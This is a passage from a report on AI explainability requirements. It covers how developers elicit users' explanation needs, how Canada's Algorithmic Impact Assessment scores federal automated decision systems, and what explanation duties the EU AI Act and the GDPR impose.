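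The tool gave the third infant an 8% risk of cerebral palsy, and Hanne wondered why the figure was not 0 or 1%. She and a colleague followed the graph to the last 30 seconds of the video, where they noticed a clenched fist. They judged that, without other signs, it was probably a coincidence. The eighth infant was a harder case because the tool gave a risk of 76%, while the clinicians thought the risk was low. Hanne's first thought was "what did I miss?" She watched the video again and did a further assessment of the infant's movements, which went poorly. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to watch the child more closely.

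The developers had expected to need post hoc methods such as LIME. The graph showed where in the video the score rose but not how the model worked, and the clinicians supplied a reason for the rise themselves. The model may have responded to something other than the clenched fist. Sporsem and colleagues recognise the risk that clinicians will read their own reasoning into the tool and trust it too much, or will assume they have missed something whenever its score differs from their judgement. Hanne's reaction to the 76% score suggests the second risk is real.

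The study shows how three clinicians came to trust a tool, but not whether the tool deserved that trust. Sporsem and colleagues report no later diagnosis for the eighth infant, so readers cannot tell whether the tool or the clinicians were right. Two co-authors were also informants, and one of them may benefit financially from the tool.

### When asking people does work

In *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?*, Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable view of interviews. They studied an ordinary web-based personnel management system at a large German IT consulting company, comparing two focus groups of six people, 18 individual interviews and an online survey. Of the 895 people who started the survey, 277 finished it and 188 gave usable answers.

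Interviews produced 10 to 13 distinct explanation needs per hour of participants' time, compared with about nine for the survey and four to six for the focus groups. The survey collected the most needs in total, though more than a fifth of its answers were repeats once respondents had seen a checklist. Most of the needs from the interviews did not appear in the survey, which is a good reason to use both methods.

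The checklist set out types of explanation need, such as how to operate the software or why it behaved in a certain way. Nine interviewees spoke freely before seeing it, naming an average of 10.7 needs each, and their average rose to 14.8 once they had seen it. The other nine had the checklist from the start and named an average of 11.7. Obaidi and colleagues recommend leaving the checklist until later because they think an early one narrows people's thinking. However, the groups were small, and the interviews that began without a checklist lasted about four minutes longer on average, which may account for some of the difference.

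Sporsem and colleagues note that the German comparison conflicts with their own findings and that it left out observation. The two results are easier to reconcile given that the consultants were discussing a program their company already used, while the clinicians had to imagine a kind of tool they had never worked with. The studies also measured different things. A count of needs gives a puzzling menu label the same weight as a doubtful diagnosis, but in Norway a single question from Hanne changed the design.

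A long list of needs can also mislead a team. Obaidi and colleagues describe a "why-not mentality", in which people who are asked whether they want an explanation tend to say yes because they see no downside. But explanations can clutter a screen and add to the user's mental load. Some of the needs that Obaidi and colleagues counted were also about missing features, which a team would meet by changing the product.

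In *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs* (2026), Burgath, Vahlhaus and colleagues tested whether people could state their explanation needs without a prototype. They gave 13 employees of Avacon Netz, a German electricity and gas network operator, tables listing step by step what a user does and how the software responds. Six tables described Microsoft Teams and six described Envilio, an electrical grid design program that the company had only recently introduced. The employees spent 40 to 50 minutes reading the tables and noting where they would want an explanation.

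Participants stated 153 needs. Two researchers independently sorted these by type and agreed in about three-quarters of cases. Envilio accounted for 105 of the needs and Teams for 48, although the Envilio tables had slightly fewer steps. People can evidently ask useful questions about software that is fairly new to them if they have a detailed description of it.

This weakens but does not refute the claim that users must see a system work first. Both products already existed, and the researchers did not check whether the same needs arose in use. About a third of the needs concerned how to operate the software. A table can also list only the steps that its writer foresaw. A table for the Norwegian tool would have included the display of a risk score, but Hanne asked her question because a particular score didn't match what she had just seen in a child.

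Burgath and colleagues describe an older usability experiment that suggests teams need both approaches. Experts inspected written use cases for likely problems, and users thought aloud while trying the software. Only 24% of the problem types came up in both the inspection and the user trials. Another 42% came up only in the inspection, and 34% only in the trials.

### Scenarios for a nuclear robot

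Researchers have used scenarios to find out what operators would ask a robot in a nuclear waste store, because a team can hardly put an unfinished one there. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes an earlier study that presented 16 stakeholders with scenarios from safety-critical nuclear settings and asked what information they would want. The researchers then compared the answers with the way people explain things. This appears to be the study that Taylor, Jay and colleagues published as *Should AI Systems in Nuclear Facilities Explain Decisions the Way Humans Do?* (2022). Taylor, Luckcuck and others followed it with a nuclear case study, *Eliciting Explainability Requirements for Safety-Critical Systems* (2025). Habiba and colleagues group the case study with work that supports particular activities rather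 than the whole process from elicitation to validation.

Scenarios give people something definite to react to. They may also produce franker answers, because people have to apply a principle to a case instead of only saying they value it. *Toward Stakeholder Driven Explainability for Ethically Constrained Physical AI* (2026) reports using scenarios in five group sessions with 20 participants, who represented four stakeholder roles.

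To illustrate what nuclear staff might ask, Luckcuck and colleagues describe a wheeled rover that takes radiation readings around drums of waste. When the rover changes course, its operator might ask why it went to waypoint C instead of waypoint B. The rover could answer that its sensors had detected an obstacle on the way to B, and show a picture of it. A nuclear inspector who wants to know whether the rover will obey safety rules might ask why it can't go to waypoint X. The rover would have to simulate going there and report that X is closer to a drum than the rules allow.

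Answering the operator's question requires only a good record of what the rover sensed and decided. Answering the inspector's requires an extra function in the decision-making software, which would be expensive to add late. Luckcuck and colleagues therefore want teams to design explanation in from the start and to consult representative samples of every group that will rely on it. The Norwegian team added its graph after training the model, but a team that waited for the rover's first trial might discover the inspector's question too late. The rover example is imaginary, and Luckcuck and colleagues had not yet built the design. They took the two kinds of question from earlier research and accept that a real project might need others.

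Some professionals can say what they need without a scenario. *Explainability as a Compliance Requirement* (2025) draws on interviews with ten practitioners in safety-critical industries about AI tools that turn written requirements into design documents. The practitioners wanted to trace each element to its source, see a clear justification for the tool's choices and check the result against the applicable rules. An auditor would ask for the same things, so the practitioners probably had a domain norm to draw on that the clinicians lacked. Explanation needs in factory work may be less settled. Mević and Krivić, in *Explainability Requirements for Industry 5.0*, began an exploratory study of semiconductor production because little was known about what practitioners there need from systems that predict product quality. The two researchers are working towards explanations that adapt to each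 person's role.

### Turning observations into requirements

Sporsem and colleagues propose a new category, Evaluative Requirements, for what they saw in the clinic. An Evaluative Requirement specifies what evidence a system must present, and what users must be able to do with it, so that they can test their own judgement against the output. The idea comes from the researcher Tim Miller, who argues that systems should offer evidence for and against several possibilities instead of recommending one answer and justifying it. The Norwegian tool only partly does this, since it still gives one overall score. Sporsem and colleagues warn that such checking slows people down, so managers who expect AI to save time should hear about it early. They also advise against applying a solution in another field without a local study.

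A fixed sentence pattern could help with the vagueness that troubled the Daimler Truck participants. Köhl and others proposed one in 2019, in which a requirement names the system, the target group, the context, the thing to be explained and the relevant aspect of it. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) adds the goal of the explanation and allows one system to explain another, as when a phone app explains a coffee machine. A requirement for the Norwegian tool might read: when clinicians review an infant's video, the tool must show them which five-second windows raised the predicted risk, so that they can watch those windows again and decide whether they agree. A tester could give clinicians a video with a high score and see whether they find the right windows and form their own view.

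The developers learned to ask for five-second windows by watching three clinicians replay a video, after a hospital had agreed to let them test the tool on infants. They would not have learned this from the pattern. Many of the smaller firms the ICO heard from could not afford such a study. They could start with written use cases and a few interviews, then test a prototype only on cases where the system and an experienced person disagree, since the Norwegian team learned almost nothing when the two agreed on the first infant. Burgath and colleagues plan to use their tables in a live development project and check whether the needs people state on paper arise when they use the software.

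## Scoring impact: Canada's algorithmic impact assessment

Interviews, prototypes and scenarios show a team what people want explained, but the team still has to decide how much explanation the project must provide. Canada's federal government bases part of that decision on a score. Before a federal department uses software to make or support a decision about a client, such as someone applying for a benefit, its staff must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The score from their answers places the system at one of four impact levels, each with its own duties, including a duty to explain.

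These duties come from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect on 1 April 2019. The Secretariat writes administrative rules for federal departments and maintains the questionnaire. It defines an automated decision system as any technology that assists or replaces human judgement, from a set of rules to a neural network. The Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the directive covers systems that only support a decision, so a department can't avoid the questionnaire by leaving the final decision to an officer.

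The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the official guide, tells departments to complete the questionnaire twice, first at the start of the design phase to learn which safeguards they will need, and again before the system goes into use to check that the answers describe what they built. They publish the second set of results on a government website.

### Where the 169 points come from

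The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, in six areas.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of all risk points (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |

A work permit system can illustrate the questions. *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), from Canada's federal immigration department (IRCC), covers software that sorts work permit applications made inside Canada and automates positive eligibility decisions. IRCC wanted to help its officers process applications more efficiently. Its assessment used an older version of the questionnaire. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) contains the wording that a similar project would have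 had to answer in spring 2025.

The team would record under "project" whether the work attracts intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation, and whether it serves groups that face discrimination. It would state under "system" who developed the software and whether staff could carry on without it. The only scored question about the decision is on its subject, for which the team would tick "access and mobility", the category that includes immigration.

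The impact questions are closer to an applicant's concerns. The team rates how much the decision could affect people's rights and freedoms; their equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy; their health; and their economic interests, each on a scale from "little to no impact" to "very high impact". The team also judges how long the effects could last, whether they are reversible, and what would happen to someone the system wrongly included or overlooked. Under "data", the team reports whether the system uses personal information, how highly the government classifies that information, who collected it, and whether the training data represent the people the department serves.

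The Secretariat sets the points for each question by judging its significance relative to the others, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group. The use of personal data, for example, adds points. The weights therefore depend on officials' views of what matters. The group warns that people who misinterpret such measurements may expect more from a governance tool than it can deliver.

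Under this weighting, data can add slightly more to the score than impact can. That makes sense for deciding how much security and oversight a system needs, but it is a weaker guide to how much explanation is needed. One department could use a great deal of classified information for a decision that hardly affects anyone, while another could refuse someone a disability benefit on the basis of four simple facts. The person refused the benefit has the greater need for reasons. Data do affect how much explanation is needed, as the ICO's factors showed, but mainly when a person could dispute or change the facts. The Canadian questions concentrate instead on sensitivity, source and quality.

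Scoring lets the Secretariat distinguish between systems that do similar work, which is harder under the European method of attaching duties to a list of uses. For example, two immigration tools can receive different impact levels because one makes decisions alone from unreliable data and the other helps an officer read a form.

### How much an opaque model adds

Two questions deal directly with the two kinds of black box, secret models and incomprehensible ones. The team states whether the algorithm will be a trade secret and whether the algorithmic process "will be difficult to interpret or to explain".

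Both questions fall under "algorithm", an area whose nine questions are worth at most 15 points, or 8.9% of the total. Opacity can account for only some of those points, because the area also covers whether the model keeps learning in use and whether it considers protected characteristics such as race. Each impact level spans about 25 percentage points, so replacing a scoring table with a neural network could move a system up a level only if its score was already close to the boundary.

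This small weight is defensible. On Leslie's account, the need for explanation comes from the setting, so choosing a more readable model for the same decision would not reduce an applicant's need for reasons. But the questionnaire combines the need for an explanation with the system's ability to provide one. Using a black box adds points, which may bring a stronger duty to explain, and a black box makes that duty harder to meet. A team can separate the two by first working out the score with both opacity questions answered "no". The result shows roughly what level the context requires, and the team can check whether its preferred model could meet the duties at that level before committing to it.

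The second opacity question also doesn't specify who needs to understand the system. A logistic regression is easy for a statistician to interpret but hard for most applicants, so two teams with the same model could honestly give different answers. A team could avoid this by naming the people it has in mind, such as the officers who will have to justify a refusal.

The 2023 version of the directive requires the government to keep the right to access and test proprietary software for audits, investigations and court proceedings. This right doesn't directly help applicants, though it may make it easier for the department to find out why the software produced a result.

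### Mitigation: a worked example

Another 41 questions cover mitigation, or what the department has done to manage the risks. They are worth up to 77 points, with 10 for consultation and 67 for data quality, procedural fairness and privacy together. Departments gain points for measures such as testing data for bias, logging when staff override the system, and giving clients a way to challenge decisions. Two questions concern explanation. One is whether the audit trail, the system's record of its own operation, captures information that could help explain a decision. The other is whether the system can produce reasons when someone requires them.

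The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat combines the two scores by deducting 15% from the raw risk score if the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum. Otherwise, the raw score stands. The result, called the current score, is expressed as a percentage of the maximum. A score of up to 25% puts the system at Level I (little to no impact), 26% to 50% at Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% at Level III (high) and above 75% at Level IV (very high).

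Suppose a system has a raw score of 90 out of 169, or 53.3%, which is Level III. Eighty per cent of 77 is 61.6, so the department needs 62 mitigation points to earn the deduction. The deduction lowers the score to 90 × 0.85 = 76.5, or 45.3% of 169, which is Level II. With only 61 mitigation points, the system stays at 53.3% and Level III.

A single mitigation point can thus change the level, and without it the other 61 do not lower the score. Under the 2023 version of the directive, a human must make the final decision at Level III, while a Level II system may make decisions without one. A department just short of the threshold has a strong incentive to add one more measure, and the easiest one may have little to do with the main risk.

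The deduction can lower a system's level only if its raw score is in the lower part of a band. Dividing each cut-off by 0.85 gives the highest raw score at which a system can drop a level: about 29% for Level II, 59% for Level III and 88% for Level IV. A system with a raw score of 62% would still score 52.7% after the deduction, so it would remain at Level III however carefully the department managed it.

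### Whether mitigation can change the level

The example seems to conflict with another statement in the same guide, that implementing mitigation measures "does not alter the impact level assigned to a project", but the surrounding text largely resolves this. That statement refers to the measures in Appendix C of the directive, which a department must carry out because of the project's impact level. The questionnaire's mitigation questions come earlier, while the department is still determining that level. A department therefore can't lower a Level III project to Level II by appointing the peer reviewer that Level III requires.

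The tool probably works as in the worked example, with the current score rather than the raw score determining the level. The guide doesn't say this outright, but the deduction would otherwise be pointless, and notes in a copy of the Government of Canada's code for the tool describe an impact assessment "combining raw impact score and mitigation score".

In practice, the two kinds of mitigation overlap. Some of the directive's duties, such as providing a way to challenge decisions, also earn mitigation points. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, a level can change only when a department completes a new assessment with updated information. Every department has to complete a second assessment before launch. A department could therefore begin at Level III, do what the directive requires, report this in the second assessment and end at Level II.

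Mitigation can also remove the directive's requirement to explain refusals individually, which applies at Level II but not at Level I. A system with a raw score of 45 points, or 26.6%, is at Level II, but enough mitigation lowers its score to 22.6%, which is Level I. Because the ability to produce reasons earns mitigation points, being able to explain refusals could, oddly, help release a department from the directive's duty to explain them. A careful department would keep giving individual explanations, since it already has the means to produce them.

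### Choosing the lowest score when the answer is unknown

The guide tells departments to answer every question so that the score will be accurate, but to select the lowest-scoring option if they don't know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department that doesn't know whether it has a safeguard gets no credit for one. But it is lenient for risk questions, because a team that has never examined whether its model is hard to explain would answer "no" and add nothing to its score.

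A system that would score 45 points if its team knew everything about it belongs at Level II. If the team doesn't know the answer to one question worth three points, the system scores 42, or 24.9%, and drops to Level I. Teams are most likely to lack answers during the first assessment, which they use to plan their safeguards before they have chosen a model or obtained the data. The second assessment should correct the error, but by then the team may have built a system that cannot produce the individual explanations required of it.

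A few of the 2025 questions allow "unsure" as an answer, including one on whether the training data contain biases that could lead to discrimination. A department that answers "unsure" must explain why, so readers of the published assessment can at least see the uncertainty.

Peer review provides a stronger check. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) tells reviewers to begin by comparing the department's answers with the available evidence and confirming the impact level. If they find discrepancies that call for a new assessment, they should pause until the department has dealt with them. Reviewers should have at least five years of relevant experience or an equivalent combination of education and experience, and should disclose conflicts of interest, which can include being paid for the review. The Secretariat suggests allowing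 one to three months.

However, the directive requires peer review only from Level II upwards. If unknown answers have wrongly put a system at Level I, no reviewer has to look at it, and clients have no right under the directive to an individual explanation. Departments could reduce this risk by completing the questionnaire twice at the design stage, once with the lowest option for every unknown answer and once with the highest. The team can leave the unknowns until later if both versions give the same level, but otherwise it should find the answers or plan for the higher level.

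### What departments must explain at each level

Appendix C of the directive lists the duties in a table. As amended in April 2023, the table sets only two standards of explanation for the four levels.

| Level | Score | Explanation | Who may make the final decision | Approval needed under Appendix C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | A general explanation, published for common results | The system | None |
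| II | 26–50% | A general explanation, plus an individual one when the department denies a benefit or service or takes regulatory action | The system | None |
| III | 51–75% | As for Level II | A human | Deputy head, the department's most senior official |
| IV | 76–100% | As for Level II | A human | Treasury Board |

At Level I, the department publishes a plain-language description that applies to everyone. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a Level I employment insurance project lists what the description must cover: the system's role in the decision, the input data and how the department obtained them, the criteria for evaluating the data, the output and how to interpret it, and the principal factors behind a decision. Explanation is the only duty in the 2023 table for a Level I system, and peer review, advance notice to clients and human involvement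 are optional. Requirements elsewhere in the directive that apply at every level still apply.

From Level II, the department must also give any client it refuses an explanation of her own case. Level I requires a global explanation, and the higher levels add a local one. A client facing a very high and irreversible impact at Level IV is entitled to the same kind of explanation as one facing a moderate and short-lived impact at Level II, so the 25% boundary between Levels I and II matters far more for explanation than the other two. The extra protection at higher levels comes from human decision-makers, reviewers and senior approval.

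The duty to explain individual decisions also depends on the result. A person whose application succeeds gets no individual explanation, which is reasonable in most cases because she has little to contest. This rule works less well for triage. If software puts a work permit application in a slow queue and an officer approves it five months later, the applicant may have lost a job while she waited. Because her application was approved, she could read the published description of the system under the directive, but she could not require the department to explain why the software put her in the slow queue.

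The government amended the directive again on 24 June 2025. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft from the preceding November, sets out the changes officials proposed to Appendix C. The draft keeps the division between Level I and the higher levels but specifies in more detail what explanations must contain. Published explanations must include the results of any reviews or audits. Individual explanations must give the reason for the decision, the main factors that led to the system's output, "such as a description of the decision tree, scoring or weights", and how officers used that output. The draft also requires advance notice for Level I systems, which were previously exempt.

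The account of how officers used the output would help people in the Smith parents' position, because an explanation of the model alone would cover only part of why they lost their child. But the draft falls short of the requirement drawn up for their case, because it sets no deadline and doesn't oblige the department to show how the result would have changed without a disputed fact.

The adopted directive differs from the draft in at least some details. The draft put the duty to consult legal services in subsection 6.3.10, but the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's guide, dated May 2026, lists it as 6.3.12. Departments should therefore take their exact obligations from the amended directive rather than from earlier summaries. Button's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, a technology vendor's guide, gives 24 June 2026 as a compliance deadline under the directive.

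### The link with procedural fairness

The idea that more serious decisions need more safeguards predates software. In administrative law, procedural fairness is the principle that officials must reach decisions by a fair process, which can include hearing the person affected and giving reasons. The 2023 directive's definition says that the law requires more procedural fairness as a decision becomes more significant and has a greater effect on a person's rights and interests. The four impact levels apply the same idea to automated systems.

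The score matches the legal scale imperfectly, because the legal scale follows the decision while the score also reflects the project, the technology and the data. Questions about the decision and its impact carry 60 of the 169 risk points. A system that earned all 60 and none elsewhere would score 35.5% and land at Level II. This case is extreme, since any real system of this kind would also earn points for using personal information, but it shows that a decision could matter enormously to a person and still be scored as having a moderate impact.

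The directive partly guards against this. It requires explanations "in addition to any applicable legal requirement", so a low score does not remove existing legal duties. If procedural fairness entitles a client to reasons for a refusal, the department must give them even at Level I. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat therefore tells departments to consult their lawyers from the concept stage, and lists the explainability of a system's outputs among the factors that affect legal risk.

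The explanation duties come from a directive, which may also matter in court. Mabkhout, in a French-language article that uses this directive as its example, writes that such instruments guide officials' discretion but are not truly binding in law. A client who received no explanation might therefore do better to argue that the department breached procedural fairness than that it breached Appendix C. The directive is still mandatory inside government, and the Treasury Board can impose consequences on departments and individuals who ignore it.

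### How the scheme has worked

The government has reviewed the directive four times. The fullest account of its early years is *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, which gives the view of the Secretariat's AI policy team and not an official position. They found that departments had published only five assessments since April 2019, and they suggest several reasons: the directive covered only systems developed or procured after 1 April 2020, the pandemic had diverted staff, many institutions may not have known about the rules, and adoption of automated decision systems had been fairly slow.

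If few departments were automating decisions, five assessments might have been nearly all that the directive required. If departments didn't know about the directive, some systems were operating without an assessment, and their clients weren't getting the explanations they were entitled to. The number of published assessments doesn't show which was the case. The Secretariat had taken no disciplinary action under the directive, which is equally consistent with good compliance and with a lack of checking.

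Bitar and colleagues noted that the directive required a "meaningful explanation" without defining one. They recommended criteria covering the system's role, the training and client data, how the system processes that data, and its outputs. The 2023 amendments introduced new explanation measures. A list of topics is easier to check than the word "meaningful", but it doesn't establish how much detail is enough. A department could cover every item in a few generic sentences without helping a refused applicant decide whether to appeal.

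They also point out that approximating how a model produced its output doesn't guarantee an explanation that clients can understand. Running LIME on a work permit model would give an officer a list of weighted factors, but the duty is to the applicant, so the officer would still have to turn the list into reasons the applicant could follow. Bitar and colleagues note that this becomes harder as models become more complex, and they give peer reviewers, lawyers and developers a large part in judging whether a system can meet the duty.

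They also raise a doubt about human involvement, the main additional protection at Levels III and IV. People tend to treat a system's output as objective, a habit known as automation bias. An officer who nearly always accepts the system's recommendation adds little, even if she formally makes the final decision. In response, the 2025 questionnaire includes a question for departments about training staff on automation bias. The 2024 draft of the directive went further and required departments to document when humans overrode a system, and to use those records to find and correct problems. An override rate close to zero would give a reviewer good reason to investigate whether officers were deferring to the software, though it would not prove that they were.

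By autumn 2024, checking compliance had become an explicit aim. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that a senior official approve each assessment before publication. Before a system went into use, that official would also send the Secretariat a summary of how it was fair, effective, transparent and compliant. The Secretariat would publish an annual overview. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the government listed stronger senior accountability and better testing and monitoring among the improvements when it announced the 2025 amendments.

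Signed summaries should make it harder for a department to overlook the directive. But the people responsible for the system write them, so they are weak evidence that clients receive useful explanations. The Secretariat could get better evidence by collecting a sample of refusal letters and asking people without specialist knowledge to identify the main reason for each refusal and say how they would challenge the decision.

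The fourth review also proposed dropping the requirement that departments release their own source code, because the government no longer required this for any other software. Few applicants would notice, because most can't read code. Independent researchers would lose more, since they could use the code to check whether a department's published description of its system was accurate.

The federal AI register, a public list of the government's AI systems, is a newer source of information. An early version had appeared by late November 2025. The Government of Canada compiled it from existing records, including impact assessments, access to information requests, answers to parliamentary questions, descriptions of personal data holdings and an inventory of services. The register has a wider scope than the directive, because many government AI systems make no decisions about anyone, so a system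 listed without an assessment is not necessarily in breach. Outsiders can still use the register to pick out systems that appear to affect clients' rights or benefits, look for a published assessment of each, and ask the department about any that are missing.

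## Attaching explanation duties to listed uses: European law

Unlike Canada's questionnaire, the European Union's AI Act sorts systems by intended use, so two immigration tools would normally belong to the same class. A company that builds a hiring tool can look up hiring in the Act's list to see which duties apply, including duties to explain. European data protection law contains a separate right to an explanation, which depends on how seriously an automated decision affects someone rather than on a list of uses.

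### How the AI Act sorts systems

The Act bans a few practices, such as some kinds of social scoring, and requires chatbots and similar systems to disclose that they are AI. Its duties to explain outputs and decisions apply to high-risk systems.

An AI system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that is covered by the laws listed in Annex I and needs an independent safety assessment. Those laws cover products such as medical devices and toys. Other systems are high-risk if their intended use appears in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The entries are fairly specific. For example, essential services include credit scoring but not financial fraud detection, and pricing for health and life insurance but not for other kinds.

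The list includes visa triage but not film recommendation. It is less clear whether it covers the taxi driver's licence application. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, mentions tools that assess permit and licence applications as an example of systems that can restrict people's rights through bias. But it does so while discussing systems other than high-risk ones, so it apparently allows that a licensing tool could do serious harm and still be off the list.

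A listed system can also fall outside the high-risk class under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people. The provider decides whether the exemption applies and must document its decision. The provider also defines the system's intended purpose, on which the classification depends. According to the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, that purpose is set by the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A supplier that wanted to avoid the duties would therefore start by changing how it describes the product. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the European Commission has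 issued draft guidelines on classification.

### Who owes what to whom

| Rule | Who owes the duty | Who benefits | What they get |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 11 | Provider | Authorities | Technical documentation of the system's design, logic and performance |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | A system whose output the deployer can interpret, with instructions |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider, with the deployer supplying the staff | People overseeing the system | The means to understand its limits and override it |
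| AI Act, Article 26(11) | Deployer | Person affected | Notice that a listed high-risk system is in use |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | Person affected, on request | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Controller, the organisation responsible for the data | Person the data describe, on request | Meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision |

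Article 13 requires less interpretability than it may seem to. Suppose a hiring tool gives a candidate 72 out of 100. An employer can interpret that score if the instructions explain what it measures, how often the tool is wrong and for which groups it is less accurate, but this information doesn't explain why the candidate got 72. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output only "where applicable", so the Article does not specify how much of the model's reasoning an employer must be able to follow.

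Under Article 14, the person overseeing the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The deployer must choose someone with the competence, training and authority to do this. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so Article 14 allows some of the variation by context that a list of uses lacks.

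Article 86 gives the subject of a decision her own right to an explanation. The European Parliament added it late in the negotiations, and neither the Commission's draft nor the Council's position had anything like it. Under the current text, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right applies only if the deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person, and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

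The right to explanation in Article 86 does not cover safety components in critical infrastructure or systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product. Patients ranked by software in an emergency department can use Article 86 because Annex III includes emergency triage, but patients whose scans are read with an AI medical device generally cannot, even though a missed tumour may harm them more than a long wait. EU or national law can restrict the right further, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

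Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025), in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for Austria's social ministry, address several unclear points about Article 86, including how much the system must have contributed to a decision. The Act's recital 171 refers to decisions based "mainly" on the output, which would exclude many cases in which an official also used her own judgement. They prefer a wider reading that covers any use capable of substantially influencing the result, partly because a narrow one would add almost nothing to data protection law. They also conclude that Article 86 does not apply if a provider has validly exempted its system under Article 6(3). But a deployer of a high-risk system cannot avoid the duty by claiming that it used the system only in a minor way, and has to explain that minor use.

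The duty falls on the deployer, who may know little about the model. A small firm that buys a hiring tool must explain a rejection using whatever its supplier has provided. The firm may learn from the Article 13 instructions what a score of 72 means in general, but not why a particular candidate received it. A careful buyer would therefore use the purchase contract to require explanations of individual scores.

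Enforcement is weak in places. Wendehorst and Dorffner point out that someone who suspects a deployer used AI may have no proof, although they think the deployer should have to give some account of its decision when there are objective signs of AI use. The Act sets a specific fine for failing to notify people under Article 26(11) but none for refusing an explanation under Article 86, so member states must set their own penalties for refusals. The 2026 amendments narrow this gap for some systems. The Commission's AI Office now supervises many systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the maker of the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI built into very large online platforms, and it can fine their operators for breaching any applicable provision of the Act.

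### The data protection route

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not limit its explanation duty to listed sectors. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. Article 15(1)(h) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". If a licensing agency's software refused a taxi driver's application without human review, the driver could ask for an explanation under the GDPR.

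The word "solely" used to limit this right severely, because an organisation could add a human reviewer and argue that the decision was no longer solely automated. In late 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union partly closed this loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender or other third party draws strongly on the score. Wendehorst and Dorffner accept that this ruling removed much of the need for a separate right in the AI Act. Article 86 may add little in practice to the GDPR right, according to an essay published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme.

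The Court explained what the GDPR right includes in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing too low. She asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result. The company resisted, arguing in part that the answer was a trade secret. The information it gave her suggested that her credit was good.

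The Court held that she was entitled to a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every computing step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in access. National law cannot rule out access in advance for every trade secret.

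This standard is hard for post hoc explanations to meet because it concerns what the company actually did with the data. A readable approximation that named the wrong factors would not meet it. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that Article 86 should be read the same way, since both provisions call for "meaningful" explanations that let people exercise their other rights. The argument is persuasive, but the Court was interpreting only the GDPR. BEUC also wants deployers to explain decisions without being asked, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse a request for an explanation.

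In September 2025, Hamburg's data protection commissioner announced a €492,000 fine against a financial company for inadequate explanations. The company had used automated decisions to reject credit card applications from several customers with good credit, and it did not give them the information the law required when they asked why. The amount took account of the company's cooperation and the improvements it had made. The case shows that regulators will punish a company for failing to answer customers properly, but it gives less guidance to a company that answers using an explanation method whose accuracy is open to dispute.

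### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments to EU digital law called the Digital Omnibus. The part on the AI Act entered into force as Regulation 2026/1744 on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The legislators postponed those rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

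| Rules | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 11, 13, 14 and 26 for uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| The same Articles for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026, with the difficulty described below |
| GDPR Articles 15 and 22 | 25 May 2018 | Unchanged |

The new dates are fixed. The adopted text does not tie them to the availability of standards, although *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the consultancy usd, describes them as linked.

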